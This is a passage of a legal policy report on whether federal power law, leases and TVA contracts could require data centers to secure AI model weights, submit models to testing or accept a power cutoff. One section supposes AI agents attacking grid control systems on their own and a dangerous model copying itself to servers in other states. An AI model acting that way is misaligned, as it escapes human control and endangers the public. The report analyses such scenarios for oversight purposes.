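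The category includes any new commercial or industrial load that meets the threshold. The operator had received requests from cryptocurrency miners and electrified factories as well as data centers, and its definition does not distinguish among them. The definition excludes batteries and any existing load that does not expand.

To cover the extra work, applicants pay a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for the main study. They owe another $200,000 deposit if the operator needs to study very fast electrical disturbances. The operator refunds whatever it does not spend. Wright & Talisman's *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026) reports that FERC approved the rules unanimously. In June FERC gave similar operational reasons for wanting PJM to treat large loads as a separate category.

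A tariff based on electrical behavior would cover some sites that pose no AI risk and could miss others that do. A cryptocurrency mine may strain the grid as much as an AI campus, but it holds no model weights. An AI campus with large batteries may draw steady power while developers use it to train a dangerous model.

Treating two AI companies differently would be even harder to defend. Suppose two identical campuses are on the same transmission line, and the owner of the first has passed an outside evaluation while the owner of the second has refused one. Both campuses cost the utility the same to serve and create the same risks for the grid. If the second has to wait longer for service, the only explanation is its owner's safety record, and nothing in section 205 suggests that this is a valid reason.

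### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts are reluctant to find sweeping new powers in vague statutory language. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set limits that coal plants could not meet by improving their own equipment. The agency aimed to shift generation to cleaner sources and reduce coal's share of the country's electricity from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030.

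EPA relied on its power to base limits on the "best system of emission reduction." The justices in the majority thought the word "system" was too vague to support such a large change. In "extraordinary cases," they held, an agency must show "clear congressional authorization." They thought this case was extraordinary for several reasons:

- EPA had never used this part of the law in this way;
- its reading would have let it reshape a major industry;
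- it had no special expertise in running the electricity system;
- Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programs.

The Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine in February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The tariffs in that case were taxes on imports, which President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. The Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorize them, but only two other justices joined the part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

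Legal scholars have taken this split as a sign that the major questions doctrine has limits. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argued in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* (Notice & Comment), Max Sarinsky of New York University concluded that most justices would apply it only if the claimed power is new, transforms the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. He also thought at least five justices now use it to find the best reading of a statute, rather than as an extra hurdle for the government.

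A national FERC rule requiring AI companies to test their models would probably meet all three of Sarinsky's criteria. FERC has not previously told electricity customers how to test their products, and the rule would turn an energy regulator into an AI regulator. It would also affect one of the country's most important industries. FERC's lack of AI expertise would also count against the rule, as EPA's lack of electricity expertise did in 2022. A rule about remote switches for grid emergencies is much closer to FERC's usual work and would probably not raise a major question.

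Some lawyers think FERC could face a challenge under the doctrine well before it tries to regulate AI. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, wrote that the energy secretary's proposal on connecting large loads put the doctrine "definitely in play," according to Energy Central's *DOE data center fast track plan draws fire*. He thought the secretary's admission that the proposal's claim of authority was new would alert the courts. Lindsay See, a current FERC commissioner, argued West Virginia's side of the 2022 case before the Supreme Court.

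The doctrine might not decide a case about condition B, because *NAACP v. FPC* and the CAISO decision already support rejecting the condition. A judge who disliked the doctrine could still reject it based on those cases and the ordinary meaning of "just and reasonable" and "practice."

### The best case for a broader tariff

Supporters of an AI safety condition can point to the Act's broad language, since section 206 covers "any" practice affecting a rate. In *NAACP v. FPC*, the Supreme Court also recognized that the Federal Power Commission could consider questions other than prices, including conservation, environmental and antitrust questions. FERC already considers cybersecurity because an attack can interrupt the supply of power. As individual customers come to use as much power as a power plant produces, the security of their equipment becomes more relevant to the grid.

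Voluntary terms filed under section 205 would strengthen this argument. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* described section 205 as the more flexible route. A utility could offer faster transmission service to any large load whose site passed an independent security audit, arguing that well-protected sites are less likely to disconnect suddenly. FERC could accept these terms without first proving that the existing tariff was unlawful. If nobody objected, a court might never consider whether FERC had the authority to accept them.

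This argument is fairly good for a security audit, provided the utility has evidence that the audit reduces risks to the grid, but it is much weaker for testing AI models. As *Detroit Edison* showed, a utility's consent does not extend FERC's jurisdiction. FERC could also decide that a testing requirement did not belong in a tariff, since the D.C. Circuit has read section 205 as requiring utilities to file only practices that significantly affect rates and service. A company that failed the AI test could still claim discrimination if a competitor with the same electrical needs got faster service.

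Courts have not decided whether FERC may impose a condition that has a small but real benefit for the grid if its sponsors mainly want it for AI safety. A requirement to secure a site's power controls could raise this question. FERC would have a stronger legal case if it had evidence that each requirement's benefits to the grid alone justified its cost.

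## How far do federal reliability and emergency powers reach into a data center?

FERC's tariffs mostly reach a data center through the utility or supplier that takes transmission service for it. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which covers grid reliability, applies more directly. It gives FERC jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system," and in 2026 regulators began using it to draft rules for data centers themselves. The energy secretary also has two emergency powers that might reach a data center. But Congress wrote all three provisions to keep the grid working, which limits their use for AI safety.

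### How section 215 works

Congress added section 215 in 2005, two years after a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Until then, the industry's reliability rules were voluntary. The bulk-power system includes the high-voltage network, its control systems, and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not facilities used in local distribution.

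FERC oversees the reliability standards but does not write them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private nonprofit that FERC has certified for this job, does that. The process has five main steps:

1. NERC drafts a standard, industry members comment and vote on it, and NERC's board decides whether to adopt it.
2. NERC files the standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.
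3. If FERC disapproves of a standard, it has to send it back rather than rewrite it. But FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter.
4. NERC registers the companies that must comply, and regional organizations audit them.
5. NERC can penalize a violator after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and FERC can review the penalty or impose one itself. The maximum is more than $1 million per violation per day, though a penalty must bear a reasonable relation to how serious the violation was.

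Section 215's reliability standards apply to places and companies that are largely outside FERC's rate authority. Only Alaska and Hawaii are exempt, so the standards apply in Texas, where FERC has little authority over the rates of the main grid operator, ERCOT. Section 215 also expressly covers the publicly owned utilities and cooperatives that section 201(f) exempts from most of this part of the Act, so a campus that buys power from a Virginia cooperative would face the same standards as one that buys from Dominion.

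The subject matter is much narrower. A standard must provide for "reliable operation," which the Act defines as keeping equipment within its thermal, voltage and stability limits so that a sudden disturbance does not cause cascading failures. Section 215(i) adds several restrictions:

- NERC may develop and enforce standards only for the bulk-power system.
- Neither NERC nor FERC may use section 215 to order new power plants or transmission lines.
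- Neither may set standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services."
- States may still protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of their own electric service, as long as they do not contradict a reliability standard. If NERC or an affected party claims that a state has done so, FERC must decide within 90 days.

Adequacy means having enough power plants and lines to meet demand. NERC can warn that a region is running short, but it cannot make data centers bring their own generation, which PJM tried to encourage with its curtailment plan. "Safety" in this list most naturally refers to hazards such as fire and electrocution, so it probably does not prohibit a rule about AI. That does little to help an AI safety condition, which would still have to contribute to reliable operation.

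### Data centers that drop off the grid together

When a short circuit occurs on a transmission line, the voltage nearby dips for a fraction of a second until protective equipment isolates the problem. Many data centers are set up to switch to batteries and backup generators when this happens, to protect their servers. If dozens of sites switch at once, the grid has far more generation than it needs, and voltage and frequency rise. A large enough rise could damage equipment or cause power plants to shut down.

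In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand dropped off the grid this way in northern Virginia. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts dropped off the same way in Dominion's territory, equal to the demand of nearly eight 500-megawatt campuses. The grid's own protection systems had cleared the fault as expected, according to *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's Meier (2026). PJM called the 2026 event the largest of its kind in its history (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*).

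These events also matter legally, because Section 215 requires a connection to reliable operation. A measured loss of 3,800 megawatts is much better evidence of that connection than a forecast of AI demand. The National Law Review noted that FERC based its 2026 order on data center standards largely on NERC's evidence of reliability problems, and not just on forecasts of growing demand.

### From alerts to mandatory standards

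NERC started by gathering information. It set up a task force on large loads in 2024, and in September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert about how the industry connects and operates them. Grid planners and operators had until early January 2026 to respond, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Update*. (Texas RE is the regional organization that enforces NERC's standards in most of Texas.)

On April 16, 2026, NERC's board voted to issue a rare Level 3 alert, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) described as an urgent call for the industry to take specific steps. NERC issued the alert on May 4 and required companies to respond by August 3. The alert listed seven "essential actions," including better computer models of large loads, testing before a site enters service, and devices that record faults, according to Climate Solutions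 Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*.

The alert was for utilities, grid operators and others already on NERC's registry. NERC (2026) acknowledged in a paper about the alert that data centers were not on the registry. An alert also lacks the legal force of a standard. NERC therefore started two more projects, one to register data centers and one to write standards for them. In March it told FERC that it intended to file the first results by the end of the year.

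FERC turned this plan into an obligation on July 16. Its order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), stated that the problem needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines." FERC set three deadlines:

- by December 31, 2026, NERC must file one or more standards for computational loads, meaning loads that consist of servers and other information technology equipment;
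- by the same date, FERC expects revised registration rules that cover these loads;
- by March 1, 2027, NERC must file a plan for further standards.

Under the proposed rules, NERC would register data center owners and operators. In April, NERC suggested including sites with at least 20 megawatts of demand connected at 60 kilovolts or more. After industry comments, it raised the thresholds in August to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation from the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, cites NERC's estimate that the new thresholds would cover 86 percent of the roughly 79,500 megawatts of U.S. data center load expected by the end of 2027. A threshold of 75 megawatts would cover 80 percent.

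The standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October with the August thresholds intact, but they still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC does not appear to have approved the standards by early December. Brinckman expected approval in the first quarter of 2027.

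### What the draft standards would require

The drafts NERC published in August draw heavily on rules that already apply to utilities and power plants. Meier summarized the duties as follows:

| Draft standard | Duties of the data center's owner or operator | Duties of utilities and grid operators |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001: connection, studies and modeling | Cooperate with grid studies, and document that the site's computer model matches its installed equipment | Write connection requirements for these loads, study new or changed sites, and specify what modeling data they need |
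| CLO-002: operations and communications | Supply operating data, follow operating instructions, train staff to receive them and maintain a way to communicate | Specify the data they need and maintain a way to reach the site's operator |
| CLO-003: protection and monitoring | Record when circuit breakers open or close, and set up a process for choosing protection settings | Record faults and disturbances if they own the site's main transformer; otherwise the site's owner does this |

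The modeling data would include how much of a site's load is information technology and the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of that equipment. The data would have to be updated at least every 13 months. This is probably the closest any federal electricity rule has come to covering what a data center's computers are for. Planners want this information because different kinds of computing draw power in different patterns. An entry such as "AI training" would help them model the site but would not reveal what the AI can do.

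The duty to follow operating instructions matters more for condition C. The draft standards place obligations directly on retail customers, and FERC objected to PJM's curtailment plan partly because it did the same. FERC can consider the standards under section 215 because they would regulate how a site interacts with the high-voltage grid, and that section applies to users as well as utilities.

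None of the three drafts directly requires a site to stay connected during a brief voltage dip, so they probably would not have prevented the July event. NERC wanted to start with procedures and set technical limits later. Its large-load working group is preparing a request for a second round of standards on how quickly demand should return after a disturbance and on "ride-through," a site's ability to keep drawing power during one. The new limits could have different start dates for sites already running or with signed connection agreements. Two further requests would cover reporting and investigating unexpected events, and studying what happens when a cluster of data centers disconnects.

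### Is a data center a "user" of the bulk-power system?

NERC's plan depends on treating a data center as one of the "users, owners and operators" that section 215 covers. The ordinary meaning of "user" favors NERC, because a campus that takes 500 megawatts from high-voltage lines uses the bulk-power system. The events in Virginia showed that such users can disturb it. Section 215 also requires NERC to divide its fees among "end users," which suggests that Congress considered customers a kind of user.

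A data center owner could argue the opposite from the same phrase. Congress wrote "end users" when discussing who pays, but only "users" when discussing who must comply. If every customer counts as a user, NERC could write standards for a household's air conditioner, which also depends on the high-voltage grid. NERC's thresholds prevent that in practice, but they come from its own rules, not the statute. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept NERC's or FERC's interpretation.

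NERC probably has the better argument. A rule about staying connected during a voltage dip does not set the price or terms of a retail sale, and NERC probably could not protect the system without regulating customers as large as power plants. Its argument is weaker for a data center that receives its power over local distribution lines, because Congress excluded those lines from the bulk-power system.

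### What the cybersecurity standards protect

Congress mentioned cybersecurity in section 215, and NERC has mandatory "critical infrastructure protection" (CIP) standards for it. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a revised version of one, CIP-003-11, which covers security management for grid control systems, including the less critical ones.

A company subject to these standards first identifies the computer systems that operate or monitor important grid equipment. It ranks each system by how much harm its loss or misuse could do to the grid, mainly within about 15 minutes, and the highest-ranked systems need the strongest protection. The company must check the backgrounds of people with access, control who enters the rooms, restrict connections to outside networks and report attacks.

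These measures closely resemble condition A, but model weights would be excluded at the first step because copying them has no effect on the grid. The statute likewise defines a cybersecurity incident as one that disrupts, or tries to disrupt, devices and networks "essential to the reliable operation of the bulk power system," so a theft can be a disaster for national security without meeting the definition.

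### Testing the three conditions against section 215

Condition A could rest partly on this authority. An intruder who gained control of several large campuses could deliberately cause a sudden loss like the one in July, so NERC would have good reason to require secure power controls at each site. Opponents could argue in a tariff case that grid security belongs in a different part of the Act, but they could not raise that objection here. According to Meier, NERC's large-load group had a security proposal on its list in August and was referring it to a separate security working group.

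Such a standard might also cover the software that schedules computing jobs, which can change a site's demand abruptly. That software often has access to the machines that hold the weights, so protecting it could make the weights harder to steal. NERC would still have to justify each requirement by its effect on the grid. It could require background checks for staff who can shut down the cluster, but it would struggle to justify the same checks for a researcher who can download the weights but has no control over the site's power use.

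For condition C, the power cutoff, section 215 solves one problem that PJM could not. NERC could directly require the data center's owner, rather than its utility, to install disconnection equipment, as FERC has done with remote-disconnection equipment in tariffs. Under the draft operating rules, a grid operator could also instruct the site to reduce its demand when the system is in danger. Under the Act, NERC's penalties for violations may include "limitations on activities, functions, or operations," as well as fines. But NERC could penalize only violations of a reliability standard, and the grid operator's instruction would have to serve the grid.

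Opening the breaker between the campus and the grid also may not stop the AI, because a data center's batteries and generators are supposed to keep its computers running in an outage. A cutoff that works for AI safety would have to shut down the backup power too, which has almost nothing to do with protecting the bulk-power system. In fact, grid operators often want the backup generators to run in an emergency.

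Condition B, independent testing, has no evident basis in federal reliability law. Reliable operation includes withstanding a cyberattack, but section 215 requires grid users to protect the grid from attacks and does not regulate everyone who makes a tool that an attacker might use. NERC's proposed registration would also often miss the company that condition B targets, because it would cover a data center's owner and operator, and an AI developer that rents computing there might be neither.

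### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act dates from 1935 and is broader than section 215 in that it lets the government act without first writing a standard. The energy secretary, who now holds this power, can use it during a war or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of the facilities or fuel to produce it, or "other causes." The secretary can then require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of power and temporary connections between facilities, without notice or a hearing.

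Wright has used this power often. In May 2025, he ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep operating past its planned retirement, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged it, arguing that there was no real emergency. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, an Energy Department order let ERCOT call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites to help avoid blackouts. The department issued similar orders farther east during the same storm.

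The January orders are a useful precedent for emergency orders that involve equipment behind a retail customer's meter. But their aim was almost the reverse of condition C. A data center that runs its own generators takes less power from the grid, which leaves more for everyone else, and its computers can keep working. The orders also relieved a shortage of electricity, which is the core purpose of section 202(c).

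### Grid security emergencies under section 215A

Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with attacks and certain natural threats to the grid. Under the U.S. Code, the president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This can involve a solar storm, a direct physical attack, or a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse. The event may be under way or imminent, and it must involve significant adverse effects on the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, meaning parts of the bulk-power system whose loss would harm national security, the economy or public health. The president must also promptly notify Congress.

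| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | The energy secretary, except in wartime | The president, in writing |
| What the secretary may order | Temporary connections, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity | Measures needed to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure |
| Who may receive an order | The section has no list; past recipients include utilities, plant owners and grid operators | NERC, its regional organizations, and any owner, user or operator of that infrastructure |
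| How long an order lasts | Only as long as the emergency; if it may conflict with environmental law, 90 days at a time | 15 days at a time, with a new presidential finding for each renewal |

If a data center counts as a "user" of critical electric infrastructure, the secretary could issue an order directly to its owner. Otherwise, the secretary could order the utility to disconnect the data center, which would probably have the same effect on its grid supply.

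Section 215A also protects "defense critical" electric infrastructure, which serves facilities that the secretary has designated as critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. An AI campus doing military work might qualify for designation. Designation would give the secretary a reason to keep the campus's electricity on, but not a general power to supervise the campus.

### Could a dangerous AI incident trigger either power?

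How far these powers reach depends mostly on whether the incident threatens the grid. Suppose someone directs AI agents on the Virginia campus to break into several utilities' control systems, and the agents begin opening breakers. This would be a malicious act using electronic communication, so the president could reasonably find a grid security emergency under section 215A. Disconnecting the campus could then be a necessary measure, provided the agents were running there and disconnection would help stop the attack. If the attack caused an electricity shortage, section 202(c) might also apply.

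Whether section 215A applies is less clear if the agents did this without a person directing them. On a broad reading, the president could focus on the act and its consequences, since the section does not say a human must carry it out. On a narrow reading, "malicious" requires someone who intends harm, and an AI system that disrupts the grid while pursuing another goal may not legally have that intent. A court would probably be reluctant to let the grid fail over this distinction, but Congress did not have autonomous AI in mind when it wrote the definition in 2015.

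Suppose that a dangerous model copies itself from the campus to servers in other states, while every data center involved continues to draw power normally. On a broad reading of section 215A, a model with strong hacking skills creates an "imminent danger" to the grid wherever it is. On a narrow reading, the president needs evidence of an impending attack with serious effects on reliability, and a general fear of what the model might do is not enough. The narrow reading seems considerably better, because the secretary's orders must protect or restore electric infrastructure. The same limit would apply if the model were helping someone build a biological weapon.

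The government could instead rely on the phrase "other causes" in section 202(c). Read most broadly, the phrase could cover any national emergency, and the secretary's power over the "delivery" of electricity would include stopping delivery to a particular customer. But the causes listed before the phrase all concern the supply of electricity or the demand for it, which suggests that the other causes should too. The section's remedies are also ways of getting power to where people need it. A court could read section 202(c) as narrowly as the Supreme Court read another emergency law in *Learning Resources*.

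The government might benefit in practice from being able to act quickly. Both sections let the secretary issue an order before a hearing, and a utility would probably obey first and challenge the order later. An order lasting only a few days might expire before a judge ruled on its legality. Such an order could give the government time to respond to an emergency, but it would be a poor basis for condition C, which requires companies to install and maintain equipment long before anything goes wrong. For an incident with no effect on the grid, the president might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry generally.

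## What can Washington demand where it owns the land or sells the power?

Agencies that regulate electricity can impose only the duties that Congress has authorized, and most of those concern rates or reliability. An agency that owns a site or sells power is in a stronger position because it can put a safety condition in the contract, and a company that wants the land or the power has to accept the condition. The main weakness of this approach is that the company can usually go somewhere else.

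### The government's freedom as an owner

The Property Clause of the Constitution lets Congress "make all needful Rules and Regulations" about property belonging to the United States, and the Supreme Court has read it broadly. In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), the Court unanimously upheld a federal law protecting wild horses and burros on public land, although New Mexico wanted to apply its own livestock law there. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the Court applied the clause to electricity, treating power from a federal dam in Alabama as federal property that the government could sell.

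The Property Clause gives authority over federal property to Congress, so an agency needs a statute before it can lease land. But leasing statutes are much looser than the Federal Power Act. One lets the energy secretary lease property at sites the department is closing or reconfiguring, on terms the secretary thinks will promote national security or the public interest. The military's leasing law has a similar standard. *NAACP v. FPC* read "public interest" narrowly, but that reading would be a weak argument against a lease term requiring protection of model weights, because the leasing laws explicitly mention national security and defense.

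The federal government's freedom to set conditions as an owner also has limits. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down an executive order that denied federal contracts to companies that had permanently replaced striking workers. The court concluded that the order made labor policy, in conflict with a statute that let employers hire replacements, and rejected the government's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers. No federal statute appears to give AI companies a similar right to refuse security or testing duties, but Congress could create one.

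The government also has to set its terms before it signs a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a new law broke promises that regulators had made to savings institutions. An agency that added a new condition to an existing 20-year lease could face a similar claim, unless the lease allowed the change.

### Two executive orders on federal sites

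President Joe Biden tried this approach six days before leaving office. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for advanced AI data centers. Applicants would have had to describe their planned AI training and security measures.

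Biden directed the two departments to include several terms in the leases, as far as their existing authority allowed:

- Tenants would follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for AI model weights.
- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to make it easier to evaluate their models for national-security and other significant risks.
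- They would report who was investing in the site and in the AI models running there, and keep out investors that either department considered a security risk.
- They would join regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and give the government access to the models on terms at least as good as market rates.
- They would pay all the costs, and obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

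The first of these terms is essentially condition A. The second is weaker than condition B because it called for "collaborative" evaluations and did not require a company to complete one before a large training run or a release. Biden's lease terms included nothing like condition C.

The evaluation term was broad, covering models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site," as well as those involved in work performed there. If a company had trained a model on private land in Texas and run one copy of it on a federal site in Ohio, the agreement would have covered that model. A lease of a federal site can therefore cover models trained elsewhere once they are run or stored there.

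President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before the departments had put its terms into practice. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), also offers federal land to data centers. It mostly concerns projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. But it aims to speed up permits and reduce regulation, and it sets no terms on model security or evaluation.

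Trump's order left the leasing statutes unchanged and cites several of them as the legal basis for offering sites. The Energy Department could therefore still put Biden's security terms in a lease, and a later president could again require them. Leases signed under one president's policy can last for decades, even if a later president changes that policy.

### What the Energy Department asks of its tenants

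The day after Trump's order, the Energy Department chose four sites for development: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). The largest project so far is at a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio.

For Oak Ridge, for example, the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) limits bidding to U.S. companies with majority domestic ownership and control. The department reviews each bidder for foreign influence and continues to review the tenant throughout the lease. If it finds a serious risk that the tenant cannot reduce, it may end the lease. The tenant must also follow the department's security requirements during development and construction, obey state and local law,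 and pay to restore the land at the end of the lease.

Two of these requirements would be useful for an AI safety condition. A tenant needs the department's written approval to sublease, which the department may withhold for any justifiable reason. If the tenant were a property developer, the department could use this approval to set terms for the AI company that wanted to move in.

The solicitation also lets the government enter the property at any time in an emergency, but only for purposes "not inconsistent with" the tenant's permitted use. Shutting down the servers of a tenant whose permitted use is running an AI data center would seem inconsistent with that use. Imposing condition C would therefore require a separate lease clause specifying who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, and whether it covers backup power.

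By late 2026, the department had announced plans for 12,800 megawatts of data centers at three sites:

| Site | Data center | New power supply | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW, at least 9,200 MW of it from natural gas | Partnership announced in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1,800 MW | 2,000 MW from natural gas, and up to 2,600 MW of batteries | Partnership announced in July 2026 |
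| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1,000 MW | About 2,000 MW, from natural gas at first and nuclear power later | Developer chosen for lease negotiations in July 2026 |

The figures for Portsmouth come from a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026), those for Paducah from the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), and those for Savannah River from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The total excludes Oak Ridge and Idaho, where the department offered land without setting the size of the data centers.

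Portsmouth accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. The Energy Department is leasing the land to an affiliate of SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had joined the venture and that construction should take six years. OpenAI will take a 20-year lease at the campus, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. If OpenAI's landlord is the SB Energy affiliate, the government can impose a testing duty on OpenAI only by requiring the affiliate to pass it on.

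The public commitments at Portsmouth are mostly about money and electricity. SB Energy will pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and equipment and for faster cleanup of the site. During emergencies and severe weather, the campus will also use less power or supply backup power to the local grid. The government has already obtained a promise to reduce demand as part of a land deal, though its purpose is to protect the grid, not to make AI safer.

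### Why federal land does not escape state electricity law

A federal site can avoid some local decisions. The Department of Energy says part of the land on offer at Oak Ridge is exempt from the city's zoning rules. The department expects tenants on the other part, which has private land around it, to follow the city's industrial zoning. Private companies on federal land do not share all of the government's immunity from state law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest.

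Federal ownership makes even less difference to the supply of electricity. Section 591 of title 40 of the U.S. Code bars federal agencies from spending money on electricity in a way that is inconsistent with state law on electric service, including state commission rulings and the exclusive territories that states give utilities. There are exceptions for some energy-saving contracts and certain military purchases. For example, a military department may choose another supplier if the local utility cannot or will not provide the unusual reliability that national defense requires.

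Section 591 would generally stop the Energy Department from buying power for the 500-megawatt campus from a cheaper company outside the local utility's territory. The section would not apply if the tenant bought the power, because the tenant would be spending its own money. But the tenant would be an ordinary retail customer, so state law would determine which companies could sell to it.

The Paducah project follows this pattern. Big Rivers Electric will sell wholesale power to Jackson Purchase Energy, a local cooperative, which will sell it to the campus at retail. The Department of Energy acknowledged that the Kentucky Public Service Commission still has to approve the power agreement. The project needs this approval even though it had the energy secretary's full support, which is strong evidence that using federal land does not remove the state from the transaction.

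The department has also declined to act as its tenants' utility. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that tenants at Idaho cannot use the department's electricity network and must either connect to a utility or build a system independent of the grid. American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* reports that applicants are responsible for their own utility connection agreements.

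A federal lease also cannot authorize new power lines outside federal land. The government can grant an easement across its own land, but Portsmouth needs new 765-kilovolt lines and four substations in southern Ohio. Where the lines leave federal property, they need Ohio's approval and the right to cross other people's land.

### Exclusive federal enclaves

State law has less force in an exclusive federal enclave, where the state has given up most of its authority to the federal government. The Constitution allows this for military bases and other "needful Buildings," usually with the consent of the state legislature. State laws in force at the transfer generally continue until Congress changes them, while later state laws generally do not apply unless Congress allows it.

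The government owns most federal land much as a private landlord would, and state law applies there unless it conflicts with federal law. Since 1940 the government has also had to formally accept jurisdiction for land to become an enclave, so one part of a base may be an enclave while a tract bought later is not. A developer has to check the history of each tract.

In 1987 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Air Force seek competing offers to supply electricity to Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, even though the state had assigned utilities exclusive territories. Congress passed the first version of section 591 later that year. But in *West River Electric Association v. Black Hills Power and Light* (1990), the Eighth Circuit again held that South Dakota's territorial law did not control service at Ellsworth, because the base was a federal enclave.

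These cases involved power for the government's own use. A private AI company in an enclave could argue that the state's territorial law did not apply there, but the local utility could reply that a commercial campus should not share a military base's immunity. Enclave status would add little for conditions A and B, because the government can already write them into a lease. It might matter more for condition C, because a federal agency that controlled the site's whole power supply would not need a utility's help to shut off the power.

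### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933. It generates and transmits electricity for about 10 million people in most of Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. Like other federal agencies, it is exempt from most of FERC's rate authority. It sells power in two ways:

- It supplies several dozen large industrial customers and federal sites directly. It could write a safety condition into its contract with such a customer.
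- It sells most of its power at wholesale to about 150 city utilities and cooperatives, which sell it to everyone else. TVA, rather than a state commission, regulates their retail rates through its wholesale contracts. It would have to require the local utility to pass on a safety condition.

A very large customer needs TVA's approval even when it buys power from a local utility. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI was building a data center in Memphis and wanted 150 megawatts from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. TVA required its board to approve any new load above 100 megawatts, and the board approved this one in November. As part of the arrangement, xAI agreed to use less power when the grid was under strain.

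This is the closest thing the United States has to a federal permit for a data center to use electricity. The president appoints TVA's board members, with the Senate's consent, and can remove them, so an administration could probably get the board to consider a safety condition. But xAI had started running its servers on portable gas turbines months before the board voted. A company that objects to TVA's terms can generate its own power or build outside TVA's region.

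TVA has fairly good legal authority to set conditions. Section 10 of the TVA Act lets the board include terms in its power contracts that it considers necessary or desirable for carrying out the Act's purposes, and a contract may let the board cancel if the buyer breaks them. Those purposes go beyond cheap electricity, since section 1 created TVA partly "in the interest of the national defense," alongside flood control, navigation and economic development.

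Condition A fits those purposes reasonably well, since a foreign government that stole the weights of a powerful AI model could use it against the United States. The same argument could support Condition B if the tests were about weapons or cyberattacks. An opponent would reply that Congress in 1933 was thinking of explosives factories, and that TVA has no more expertise in testing AI models than FERC does. A court might also read the Act's purposes narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with other statutes in *NAACP v. FPC*. Condition C would be the easiest to defend, because TVA already makes agreements with large customers about interrupting their power.

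The TVA Act also limits what the board can do. Public bodies and nonprofit cooperatives have priority for TVA's power. Section 11 makes households and rural customers the main beneficiaries and treats sales to industry as a secondary purpose that should help keep rates low for those customers. Another provision requires TVA to keep rates as low as feasible while covering its costs. These provisions would support refusing to serve a data center that would raise household bills, but they offer much less support for refusing one because its owner had not tested an AI model.

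### Bonneville and the "new large single load"

The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Energy Department, sells power from federal dams and one nuclear plant in the Pacific Northwest. The region has many data centers, which came partly for its cheap hydropower. Congress has deliberately excluded new industrial customers from Bonneville's cheapest power, which makes the agency a less useful place to attach a safety condition than it might seem.

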